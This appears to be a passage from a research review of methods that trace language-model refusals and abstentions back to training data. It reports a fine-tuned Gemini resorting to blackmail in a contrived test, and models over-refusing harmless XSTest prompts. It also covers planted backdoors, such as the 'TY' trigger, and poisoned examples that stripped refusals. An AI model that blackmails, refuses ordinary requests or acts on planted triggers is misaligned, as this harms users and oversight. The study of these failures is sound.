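The model refuses with a probability of about 53%. The answered prompt is inhibitory for refusal, with a representer value of about −0.2. If the developer deletes that prompt and retrains with 2λn still equal to 1, the score rises to 0.321, exactly as the representer value implies. They match because the training prompts do not overlap, so the refused prompt's coefficient does not depend on the answered prompt and stays at 0.401 after the deletion.

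This agreement fails when training examples overlap. Suppose the training set contains 100 copies of the refused prompt. Each copy now has a coefficient of only about 0.034, and together they give that prompt a refusal score of 3.36. If the developer deletes one copy, the coefficients of the other 99 rise slightly, so the score falls by only about 0.008, a quarter of the deleted copy's representer value. Deleting all 100 copies removes the whole 3.36. A representer value therefore measures an example's share of the current score, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing that example. Safety training sets may contain thousands of similar refusals, so the difference could be large in practice.

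### What breaks in a language model

A language model's last layer is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens in the vocabulary. Every position in the training text is a training example. In principle, the score of "Sure" as the first word of a reply is a sum over all those positions, and each position where the next token was something else contributes a small negative term.

However, only the last layer's weights have this form. The method takes the features as given, although training shaped them too. This is a serious limitation for refusals, because developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. If these matrices are only in the attention layers, the refusal examples leave the last layer unchanged and affect the model's replies only through the features. An investigator could refit the last layer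 on the refusal data and get a value for every example, but those values would describe weights that the deployed model never had.

In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd conclude that the method suits only behaviors that are obvious in the final layer. They cite their earlier experiment, in which some attacks on a training set were visible only in a network's first layer. They also note that the last layer has rarely reached a stationary point when training ends, so accurate values require extra fine-tuning. A later variant, RPS-LJE, avoids this requirement by estimating how far the parameters are from a stationary point. High-loss examples have large coefficients and can top the ranking for nearly every input of a class, a problem that RPS-LJE also reduces. If used to trace refusals, the original method might return the same few unusual ones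 whatever the user had asked.

The best deletion test on text came from the method's first author. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a small BERT model on 50,000 online comments to detect toxicity. For each of 40 test comments, they removed between 10 and 100 of the training comments that most opposed the correct class and retrained the model. Removing the opponents chosen by representer values raised the prediction for the correct class by an average of 0.021, compared with 0.149 for opponents chosen by a version of TracIn that uses the first layer instead of the last. They attribute the difference to the last layer, where examples share so much that their contributions are large but have opposite signs and mostly cancel out. They caution that this may not hold for models that generate text.

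A refusal is also a sequence of tokens rather than a single class. Each token's probability depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary, so its logarithm is not a sum of representer values. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced TracIn, notes that it is unclear how to use representer points to explain the loss on a test example. However, the difference between two tokens' scores at the same position is such a sum, and it equals the log-ratio of their probabilities. At a stationary point, an investigator could therefore use representer values to explain why a reply began with "I" (as in "I can't") instead of "Sure". This stops working after the first token, because the refusal and the alternative reply then continue from different text.

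Early evidence from text was limited. The 2018 paper has one text example, a negative film review whose top inhibitory example was a favorable review with gloomy language about a character. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar call the method's results on language only anecdotal and leave the question of what influenced one part of a generated text to future work.

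### Representation gradient tracing

Newer methods for language models keep some of the ingredients and give up the exact sum. The simplest keep only the similarity, for instance by comparing a refused request's hidden state with those of refused training prompts. Representation gradient tracing (RepT), which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, uses both similarity and gradients. For each training or test example z, it joins two vectors from one layer of the model into a signature:

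h(z) = [hidden state at the last prompt token, loss gradient at the first response token]

The hidden state summarizes the prompt, and the gradient shows how the model's activations would have to change to produce the response. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and the test example's. RepT usually uses the layer whose activations differ most from the previous layer's, or the last layer if none stands out.

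A representer value multiplies its two components, while a RepT score, which is the dot product of two signatures, adds them. A training example can therefore get a high RepT score because its prompt is similar even if its response is not, or the other way round. RepT scores also do not sum to any quantity the model computes, so they are not shares of an output.

The researchers planted bad examples in fine-tuning data and checked whether RepT ranked them first. One dataset combined 4,750 ordinary instructions with 250 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. In another, 250 of 5,000 prompts began with the trigger "TY" and had insulting replies, which created a backdoor. Two more sets each had 1,000 examples, including 100 with false answers that replaced silver with sodium or Canada with Korea. The table gives the share of planted examples among the 100 highest-ranked for Llama-3-8B,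 a Meta model. LESS and LoGra are recent gradient methods designed for large models.

| Method | Harmful replies | Backdoor | Silver as sodium | Canada as Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking (expected) | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Influence functions | 22.5% | 3.1% | 41.1% | 33.1% |
| TracIn | 18.9% | 4.8% | 41.5% | 37.9% |
| LESS | 45.3% | 4.9% | 21.2% | 25.5% |
| LoGra | 7.5% | 4.7% | 44.6% | 30.5% |
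| RepT | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 88.2% |

Results for two other models were similar, with RepT scoring between 92% and 100% and no gradient method above 56%. On the backdoor, the best score for a gradient method on any of the three models was 9.8%, compared with an expected 5% for a random ranking. RepT took 22 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, while influence functions took 20 hours.

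The detection results are impressive, but the planted examples were easy to recognize as a group. All the backdoor prompts started with the same trigger, and the harmful requests stood out from thousands of ordinary instructions. All six rival methods used gradients, so the comparison does not show whether a simple text search would have done as well. The researchers also did not remove the top-ranked examples and retrain, so the scores show that RepT can find the planted data, but not that it can identify which planted examples mattered most for a given reply.

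RepT's tests covered harmful, insulting and false outputs, and none of them traced a refusal. The harmful-data experiment comes close, because the planted examples in effect taught the models to stop refusing. After fine-tuning on ordinary data alone, Llama-3-8B gave harmful replies to 11.4% of the held-out harmful requests. Adding the 250 planted examples raised this to 100%. The planted examples were therefore inhibitory for refusal in the ordinary sense. But RepT found them because they resembled the harmful reply, and it did not measure their effect on the refusal that the reply had replaced.

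A refusal would probably be harder for RepT. Refusals are formulaic, so the gradient halves of their signatures may be nearly identical, and only the hidden states would then distinguish one refused request from another. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that the similarity of two examples' gradients depends more on the format of the answer than on the content of the task, across model sizes and stages of training.

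Agreement with another method would be a useful check, but the two may not agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, hidden states, text embeddings and shared words agreed little with one another about which training examples mattered, and how much they agreed depended on the task. Two methods can both find planted data and still rank the rest of the training set very differently.

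### Built-in prototypes and retrieval

Another approach is to build the sum into the model from the beginning. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, describe PRISM, which replaces the standard output stage with a bank of learned vectors called prototypes. At each position, the model activates a small number of prototypes p₁, p₂, … with non-negative strengths a₁, a₂, …, and its token scores are

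scores = Wr + Σᵢ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

where r is a residual, the part of the hidden state that the prototypes leave unexplained. The equation resembles the representer sum, but it has one term for each active prototype instead of one for each training example. Although the strengths are never negative, a prototype can still hold a token back, because Wpᵢ can contain negative numbers.

Training pulls each prototype toward real examples, so an investigator can look up the training passages around it. In a model trained on children's stories, the sentence "it can be fixed with a little ___" activated one prototype that favored "bit" and another that favored words such as "love" and "care". Ley and colleagues scored how close the prototypes stayed to real text, with 1 as the best score. A model trained this way from scratch scored 0.987, but adding prototypes to a finished model gave at most 0.473. The method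 is therefore of limited use for explaining refusals by existing chat models.

PRISM users can also suppress a behavior without further training by turning down a prototype. This is good evidence that the prototype contributes to the behavior, but it doesn't show that removing the nearby training passages would have prevented it, since a similar prototype might have formed from other text. To help answer whether removing them would have, PRISM includes influence functions restricted to the prototypes, which run about 500 times faster than comparisons of full gradients. Ley and colleagues present the method as a way to find what made an output likely, and their examples are harmful responses, copyrighted text and false claims.

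Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, uses retrieval to link its outputs to training text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, stored embeddings of about 11 billion chunks of that text. When the model produces an output, a small network converts the model's internal representation into the same format and looks up the closest chunks. They use this method because computing influence functions on that scale is infeasible, and they call it a "scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". When they tested the index by searching for stored chunks, 96.8% of searches returned the right chunk in the top ten results. This shows that the search is accurate, but not that the retrieved text affected the output.

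Retrieval is particularly weak at explaining missing answers because it finds only text that resembles the query. A search for text similar to a refusal tends to return other refusals. The examples that made the answer less likely may resemble neither the refusal nor the answer, and similarity scores have no negative values that would mark these examples as inhibitory. Searching for the missing answer instead would help show whether the training data contained the information, but not why the model withheld it.

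## Saying "I don't know": influence functions on four open models

The sign of an influence score predicts whether a training example made a reply more or less likely, so influence functions can in principle find the examples that made a missing reply less likely. In September 2026 Luo and colleagues tested this for abstention on four open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They scored fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, changed the examples with the most extreme scores, and trained the models again. Deleting these examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, even though influence scores are meant to predict the effects of such changes. Replacing the replies in the same examples had much larger effects and could make the models abstain more or less often.

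### Ranking examples by their influence on abstention

Luo and colleagues collected 300 questions that a model should not try to answer, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. For each question, a DeepSeek chat model then wrote a target reply of one short sentence that expressed uncertainty without mentioning the topic. For a question about when AI will take over the world, the target reply was "I cannot provide a reliable answer due to insufficient information on this topic."

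The target function is the average log-probability per token of these replies:

f(θ) = (1/300) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, θ)

where xⱼ is a question, yⱼ is its target reply and Tⱼ is the number of tokens in that reply. The DeepSeek model varied its style from reply to reply, so the target does not depend on one stock phrase. It has no foil, however. The function rises when a model becomes more inclined to abstain, but it also rises when the model merely gets better at completing sentences that begin "I cannot".

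The models were OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3.5-2B from Alibaba and Gemma3-4B from Google. The number before the "B" gives the parameters in billions. All four were trained on the same 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, a public collection of prompts and replies. For each model, the researchers scored every example with EK-FAC. They took the 2.5% with the highest scores (1,600 examples) as the predicted proponents of abstention and the 2.5% with the lowest scores as the predicted opponents.

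One proponent is the exchange about Alice from Wonderland's social security number described earlier. In one opponent, a user asks whether "Luxaeterna" by Aquaria and "Shambala" are similar music "or not something you know". Although the user explicitly allows for not knowing, the reply offers a vague comparison of atmosphere and themes. An example like this could teach a model to answer when it should abstain.

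### Deleting examples or giving them more weight

If the scores are right, deleting the proponents should make a model abstain less, and deleting the opponents should make it abstain more. Upweighting the examples, by counting their loss twice, should have the reverse effects. Luo and colleagues tested deletion and upweighting on both groups and on random sets of the same size, retraining from the same base model each time.

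They measured abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The questions came from AbstentionBench, which also contains answerable questions. Another language model judged the replies.

Neither deletion nor upweighting reliably did better than the same change to random examples. In several cases, deleting proponents or upweighting opponents made a model abstain more, the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers also tried other weights and changed the number of selected examples to 800 and 3,200. If the scores were right but the effects were too small to see, a larger change should have made them clearer, but no consistent trend appeared.

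Despite these results, the scores could still be accurate estimates of the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. As Dai and colleagues also note, that effect differs from the effect of retraining without the example. But in their own grammar test, described earlier, removing examples by score did beat removing them at random.

The difference may be due to redundancy. Dai and colleagues trained small models from scratch, while Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned from far more text. If many other examples also teach abstention, removing 1,600 may hardly matter. The OLMo 3 experiment in the next section comes closer to testing this because it removes refusal data as a category. Redundancy would not explain why some effects were reversed, but those reversals may reflect chance variation between training runs.

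### Rewriting the replies

Luo and colleagues then replaced the replies in the selected examples and kept the prompts. In aligned rewriting, each new reply was one of 80 stock abstentions, such as a statement that the model cannot verify the premises of the question. In opposed rewriting, it was one of 20 stock promises to help, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." They also rewrote random examples in the same two ways. The table shows abstention recall after aligned rewriting.

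| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Proponents rewritten | Opponents rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples raised recall more than rewriting random ones in all eight comparisons, although the advantage was only about two percentage points for Gemma's opponents. Opposed rewriting lowered recall, and did so more with the selected examples than with random ones. These effects generally grew with the number of rewritten examples.

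Part of the gain came from abstaining too often. When the researchers rewrote the opponents for OLMo2-7B, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68%. For every 100 unanswerable questions in the test, correct abstentions rose from 47 to 63. Together, these figures imply that abstentions on answerable questions rose from about 14 to about 30, so about half of the extra abstentions were mistakes. Overall accuracy stayed at 70%.

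Luo and colleagues argue that the change was still targeted. Recall rose most for questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, the two kinds used in the target function. For questions that left out necessary context, rewriting the selected examples was often less effective than rewriting random ones. This suggests that the models did not simply learn to decline everything, but the comparison covers only unanswerable questions. The errors on answerable questions show that the models did not learn to distinguish cleanly between what they could and could not answer.

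General ability declined little. OLMo2-1B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 38.7% to 36.2% after aligned rewriting of the selected examples, and to 35.5% after aligned rewriting of random ones.

### Why rewriting does not test the influence estimate

It is tempting to read the success of rewriting as evidence that the influence scores were correct after all. But rewriting makes two changes at once, because it removes the original example and adds a new one. Let I(x, y) be the influence of training on prompt x with reply y, and let ỹ be the new reply. For small changes, the effect of rewriting one of N examples is approximately

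Δf ≈ [I(x, ỹ) − I(x, y)] / N

The ranking depends on I(x, y), the influence of the original example. Deleting the example tests that quantity directly, since deletion changes f by about −I(x, y)/N. The effect of rewriting also depends on I(x, ỹ), which the ranking did not use.

Suppose a proponent has an influence of 2 and an opponent −2, while a stock abstention in response to either prompt would have an influence of 20. Ignoring the division by N, rewriting the proponent raises the target function by 20 − 2 = 18, and rewriting the opponent raises it by 20 − (−2) = 22. If the method had reversed the signs, the true effects would be 22 and 18, so rewriting would appear to succeed whether or not the signs were right. Luo and colleagues accept this point and use influence only to choose which examples to rewrite.

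They also estimated how rewriting would change each example's influence on the original trained model. Scores rose in every group, but most for the opponents, whose scores went from negative to positive. This fits the retraining results for three of the models, where rewriting opponents raised recall more than rewriting proponents did. The pattern is only weak evidence that the original signs were right. It would also arise if proponents tended to have replies that already abstained, like the one about Alice, because replacing one abstention with another teaches the model little.

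Gemma showed the opposite pattern and gained much more from rewriting proponents. Its opponents shared between 12.5% and 15.2% of their examples with the other models' proponents, whereas two random sets would share about 2.5%. Luo and colleagues suggest that this overlap may partly explain the difference, but it can't establish the cause on its own.

The sign of the score mattered surprisingly little for choosing examples. On OLMo2-1B, the researchers ranked examples by the size of their influence, ignoring its sign. Rewriting the top examples worked about as well as with the signed ranking, although the signed ranking eventually had the larger effect under opposed rewriting. This is a problem for explaining why a model failed to abstain, because only the sign separates examples that encouraged abstention from those that discouraged it.

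The comparison with random examples does show that the choice of prompt matters. Every group received the same stock replies, so the larger effects must have come from the prompts selected using influence scores. A model that learns to abstain on those prompts is more likely to abstain on new unanswerable questions.

### Comparing influence scores with a probe

Those prompts may have been good choices simply because many of the selected examples involve questions that nobody could answer reliably. An investigator might find such questions without influence scores. To check this, Luo and colleagues trained a probe on separate data to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Proponents and opponents both scored well above the average training example, but other examples scored higher.

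The researchers then rewrote an equal number of examples with the highest probe scores. Choosing examples this way worked about as well as choosing them by influence under opposed rewriting, though on OLMo2-1B it had a stronger effect early in training before the two methods had similar effects. It worked much less well under aligned rewriting. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of the examples with high probe scores already had abstaining replies, so there was little to change.

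The comparison shows that influence scores do more than identify prompts that look unanswerable, but they may only be identifying unanswerable questions with confident replies. An investigator could look for these with less computation by taking the examples with high probe scores and discarding those whose replies already abstain. If rewriting the remaining examples worked as well as rewriting those chosen by influence, the gradient calculations would have added little. Luo and colleagues did not report this second comparison.

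The researchers tested several other ways of choosing examples on OLMo2-1B, including the size of the loss, the size of the gradient, and a version of influence without the Hessian. Under aligned rewriting, most of these had effects close to those of random selection, so the Hessian's curvature correction seems to have helped. They also used OLMo2-1B's ranking to choose examples for the other three models, and the effects generally remained much larger than with random examples. Developers could therefore save money by computing influence scores on a small model and using them to choose examples for a larger one.

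### The earlier case against influence functions

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* had already reported poor results for influence functions on fine-tuned language models. One experiment fine-tuned Llama2-7B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and 20 harmful requests with compliant replies. It then took harmful replies from the fine-tuned model and checked whether each method's top-ranked training example was one of the 20. The table compares three influence methods with a simple measure of similarity between the model's activations.

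| Share of harmful examples in the data | Influence methods | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |

When only 8% of the examples were harmful, all three influence methods did worse than picking an example at random. For a reply that explained insider trading, one method's top example was advice about recycling paper, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Activation similarity's top example was instructions for identity theft. On Mistral-7B, also at 8%, the influence methods found a harmful example between 10% and 21% of the time, while activation similarity found one 96% of the time.

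The test assumes that the harmful examples were influential, and there is good evidence that they were. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on the mixed data raised its rate of harmful replies from 0.24% to about 90%, while ordinary data alone raised it only to 0.48%. The 20 harmful examples had in effect removed the model's refusals, yet the influence methods could not find those examples.

One of the paper's three explanations is that approximations remove most of the useful information from the Hessian. To make the Hessian invertible, researchers usually add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. If the original curvature is close to zero in nearly all directions, the inverse multiplies nearly all of them by the same number, 1/λ, and has little effect on the ranking. The paper argues that this happens in models fine-tuned with LoRA, and its methods often performed alike with and without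 a Hessian. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC, which the earlier paper did not test, and their results suggest that a Hessian can sometimes help.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning may not have reached the stable minimum that the theory requires. In the experiments, influence methods performed poorly and erratically as training continued, while activation similarity remained accurate.

The last explanation, which the paper considers the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, and these need not match changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved Llama2-7B's parameters about as far as fine-tuning on ordinary data did, but only the harmful data removed the refusals. This argument is weaker than it looks because an influence function depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. It multiplies the change in the parameters by the gradient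 of the target function, so two equally large changes can have very different effects.

Luo and colleagues answer part of this criticism by showing that influence scores can identify examples worth rewriting. Influence scores also worked better than a probe under aligned rewriting, although the earlier paper found activations far more reliable. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Activation similarity is good at finding training examples that resemble a reply, but those examples may already teach the desired behavior, which would make them poor candidates for rewriting.

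The main criticism still stands. Someone who asks which examples caused a model to abstain wants to know how the model would have behaved without them, but influence scores showed no reliable advantage over random selection in the deletion tests.

### Safety refusals on OLMo2-7B

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment for safety refusals on OLMo2-7B, using 300 harmful requests with refusals as the target replies. Some of these refusals suggest that the model is unable to help rather than unwilling. One request is for code that generates network packets for EternalBlue, an exploit that targets Windows, and in the target reply the model declines because it lacks "the specific data or framework required". Because this is worded like an abstention, the influence scores may have picked up some examples that taught the model to admit ignorance.

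For aligned rewriting, the stock replies now cited safety rules. For opposed rewriting, they were again promises to comply. The table shows results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest, which tests for false refusals. Luo and colleagues mark higher scores as better on both.

| Change to the training data | HarmBench: proponents changed | HarmBench: random examples changed | XSTest: proponents changed | XSTest: random examples changed |
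|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| Deletion | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.472 | 0.600 |
| Upweighting | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.524 |
| Aligned rewriting | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.252 | 0.504 |
| Opposed rewriting | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.252 | 0.444 |

Deletion and upweighting were no more reliable here than for abstention. Deleting the proponents of refusal lowered the HarmBench score less than deleting random examples did, and deleting the opponents gave the same score of 0.825. Upweighting the proponents, which should have strengthened refusal, lowered the score.

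Aligned rewriting of the proponents barely changed the score on HarmBench, where the model already did well. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of attempts to get around safety training, it raised the score from 0.792 to 0.880. Rewriting random examples raised that score only to 0.795.

Opposed rewriting of the proponents halved the HarmBench score, but it was not consistently more effective than opposed rewriting of random examples. On WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, the score fell to 0.334 with proponents and 0.346 with random examples, and on another set of jailbreak prompts it fell further with random examples. Training on enough empty promises to comply evidently weakens refusals regardless of which prompts the promises follow.

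### Why both kinds of rewriting lowered the XSTest score

The XSTest score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 under aligned rewriting, which Luo and colleagues interpret as an increase in false refusals. They suspect their target function covered too broad a range of harmful requests. But opposed rewriting of the same examples also gave a score of 0.252, and training a model to promise help seems unlikely to make it refuse more harmless requests.

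*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to gut a fish, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. The XSTest scores in the experiment almost certainly cover only the safe prompts. The score of 0.252 is exactly 63 out of 250, while no whole number of prompts out of 450 rounds to it, and every other XSTest score also fits a total of 250. A score that combined both sets would have easily explained the puzzle, because aligned rewriting would lower it through refusals of safe prompts and opposed rewriting would lower it through answers to unsafe ones.

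Results on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak suggest that an increase in false refusals did not cause the fall under opposed rewriting. The score for these prompts rose from 0.644 to 0.764 after aligned rewriting of the proponents and fell to 0.288 after opposed rewriting. Luo and colleagues label this score, too, as better when higher, but it moved as a refusal rate would. If it is one, aligned rewriting increased false refusals, as they concluded, and opposed rewriting more than halved them.

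The stock promises are a more likely explanation. A model that learned from them might respond to the question about the fish by saying that it is ready to comply and then stop, without refusing or answering. Röttger and colleagues count a reply as full compliance only if it makes a direct attempt to answer, so an empty promise would not qualify. The two models would then have scored 0.252 for different reasons, one because it refused harmless requests and the other because it agreed to them without helping, and the match would be a coincidence.

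This explanation is uncertain because Röttger and colleagues classified replies by hand, whereas Luo and colleagues used automated judges, which may classify an empty promise differently. Reading the replies would show whether the explanation is right.

If the explanation is right, the HarmBench result may also overstate how often the model gave harmful help, because a judge might count a promise to carry out a harmful request as unsafe even when the reply contains nothing dangerous. The fall from 0.841 to 0.416 would still mean that many refusals had disappeared. Researchers could distinguish lost refusals from harmful help by repeating the experiment with real answers in place of the stock promises.

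## Removing refusal data from OLMo 3 and retraining

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported that OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's successor to OLMo 2, refused less after they removed training examples that seemed to encourage refusal and retrained it. The same procedure had almost no effect on most of the other behaviors they tested. Two months later, Luo and colleagues reported that OLMo2-7B still refused about as often after they deleted the examples that EK-FAC had flagged for refusal.

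### A cheap copy of the fine-tuning stage

The Allen Institute pretrains OLMo 3 on trillions of tokens, then midtrains it on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, programming, question answering and reasoning. SFT then teaches the model to act as an assistant that writes a chain of thought before its answer. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's technical report, the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter version contains about 2.27 million examples, which makes repeated retraining expensive.

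Rosser and Lee, working under Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, built a version that used less compute and started from the midtrained model. They dropped examples longer than 8,192 tokens and sampled about 25,000 of the rest, keeping the dataset's mix of categories. They trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64 instead of every parameter. The rank sets the size of the matrices the adapter adds. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, rank 64 means training about 524,000 numbers instead of about 17 million.

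The copy was rough. A language model rated only 49% of its replies as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the published SFT model and 14.5% for the midtrained model. The copy did separate its reasoning cleanly from its answer in 97.6% of replies, up from 35.2% for the midtrained model.

The researchers then picked seven behaviors on which the fine-tuned and midtrained models differed. These were using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing potentially harmful requests while trying to redirect the user. For each behavior, they wrote 100 questions and a scoring guide, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies.

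### Four ways to choose what to remove

Two of the four scoring methods were EK-FAC and the probe described earlier. Another, activation shift, compares the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Let h₀(x) be the midtrained model's average activation on a document x, and h₁(x) the fine-tuned model's. The document's score is

s(x) = v̂ᵀ(h₁(x) − h₀(x))

where v is the average of h₁(q) − h₀(q) over questions q that bring out the behavior, and v̂ is v scaled to length one. A document scores highly if fine-tuning moved the model's activations on it in the same direction as on those questions.

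The last method used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score every training example from −5 to 5. The researchers told it to ignore the example's topic and look for response habits, such as deference or hedging, that might encourage the behavior indirectly. They changed only the description of the behavior between runs, so the instructions suited some behaviors better than others.

To check that the methods could work, Rosser and Lee tried them on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. As mentioned earlier, risky financial advice made up half of the 12,000 examples in this test, and each method removed 6,000.

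| Method | Risky examples removed | Risky share of remaining data | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 50% | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 29% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 32% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 24% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 3% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than activation shift did, but lowered misalignment only about half as much. Its small advantage over random removal could be due to chance, since each rate comes from about 800 replies. The probe and the judge clearly worked, but this was an easy test for them because half of the data caused the problem and all of it was about risky finance.

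### Refusal fell, but most other behaviors did not

For the seven OLMo behaviors, the researchers removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores (about 2,500), and in a further round the top 25%. They retrained the adapter each time and compared the result with the random-removal baseline. For most behaviors, removing the top 10% caused no significant decline in the behavior and did no better than random removal, and removing the top 25% did not significantly outperform random removal. The exception was refusal, for which the probe and the judge were the most effective methods. The probe needed much less compute than the judge.

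Removing data had little effect on other behaviors, such as using the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only 50 examples, about 0.2% of the total, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Each method could have removed many times that number, but the retrained models used the phrase as often as before. In a longer series of removals, the researchers used the judge to remove more and more examples that presented both sides of an issue. The behavior declined, but no faster than when they removed examples at random.

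Removing the examples that the probe selected for ethical frameworks sharply reduced that behavior, but the retrained model also scored like the midtrained model on everything else. The training run had evidently failed to produce an assistant, so the low score is weak evidence about the effect of removing those examples.

Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold text from the training data, but the model used bold in as many replies as before. A reader disputed this finding after attempting a quick replication with Claude, in which removing bold from the right part of the data did reduce its use. The midtrained model in the replication also used bold in 69% of replies when prompted in chat format, compared with 29% in the original experiment, where the figure rose to 96% after fine-tuning. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors and may have used different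 questions.

These doubts are about bold text, not refusal, but the disagreement over the starting rate matters for other behaviors too. If the midtrained model already shows a behavior when given a suitable prompt, fine-tuning taught less of it than the comparison suggests.

### Did fine-tuning teach the model to refuse?

Rosser and Lee ran several other tests to separate what fine-tuning had taught from what the midtrained model could already do. In one, they trained the adapter on only programming problems, or only reasoning and science problems. In another, they started the midtrained model's chain of thought with "Okay, ", a common opening for its reasoning, to see whether a small push toward acting as an assistant would bring out the behavior. They also cut off the published SFT model's replies just before a behavior appeared and had both models continue from there.

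| Test | Most behaviors | Validating feelings | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove flagged examples | Little change beyond random removal | Little change beyond random removal | Fell |
| Train only on programming or reasoning | Appeared | Appeared, but less strongly | Did not increase |
| Begin the reasoning with "Okay, " | Closed much or all of the gap | Left a sizable gap | Did not increase |
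| Continue a cut-off reply | Midtrained model showed it too | Apparently taught in SFT | Apparently taught in SFT |

The researchers also took the model trained only on programming problems and added back the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. The model began to refuse again, and refused more than the model trained without the top 10%. Removing data can lower a behavior just by damaging training, as happened with ethical frameworks, but damage can't explain why adding the same examples brings the behavior back.

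The test is less informative about the ranking because a random quarter of the data would also have contained some refusals. Rosser and Lee reported no run that added a random quarter.

### Taught by examples, or part of a persona?

The explanation they prefer for the persistent behaviors is that the midtrained model has already learned one or more assistant personas. A persona is a set of habits that tend to occur together in text, such as using bold, weighing both sides and leaning liberal. Almost any training on assistant replies makes the model adopt the persona more consistently, including all of its habits. On this account, no particular set of examples taught the model to weigh both sides, so there is no such set to remove.

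The midtraining data makes this plausible. It includes several billion tokens of reasoning written by other models and about 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3, the instruction collection that supplied many of the later SFT prompts. *Olmo 3* describes this material as preparation for the later stages.

Another possibility is that SFT teaches these behaviors through faint signals spread over so many examples that removing a quarter of them leaves plenty. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because, under both, removal should fail and narrow training should succeed. Rosser and Lee tried to distinguish them by starting from OLMo 3 before midtraining. After four times as much training, this model also became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviors. Removal worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings at 10%, and training on a narrow subset reproduced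 less of the full assistant. Midtraining therefore seems to explain part of the resistance to removal, but it can't explain all of it unless the personas were already present in ordinary web text.

Refusal fits neither account well and looks more like something the model learned from identifiable examples. But a behavior that SFT teaches isn't always easy to remove. The cut-off replies suggested that SFT had also taught the model to validate feelings, yet removing the relevant data didn't work. This may be because a supportive tone occurs throughout ordinary conversations, so a model can learn to reassure people from examples that never mention feelings. Programming problems contain no equivalent source of refusals.

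### Swapping replies in Gemini's training data

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar problem with Gemini. The team studied three traits other than refusal. After SFT, Gemini sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressed distress when a user repeatedly called its answers wrong.

To find the source, the team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, using replies from different teacher models. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies doubted the date and blackmailed. Both traits largely disappeared with the replies the Allen Institute had used, which came from the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Replies from two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, led to similar results. The prompts were the same every time, so the replies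 must have made the difference. Distress, however, depended much more on the choice of prompts than on the teacher.

Google DeepMind then narrowed down which replies mattered. On 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or the OLMo reply mentioned a date. Using Gemini's replies for those prompts and OLMo's for the rest was enough to produce date confusion, and the reverse mixture removed it. Swapping replies on the 540 prompts where either reply involved role-playing had the same effects on blackmail. But when the team dropped the prompts instead of swapping the replies, almost nothing changed.

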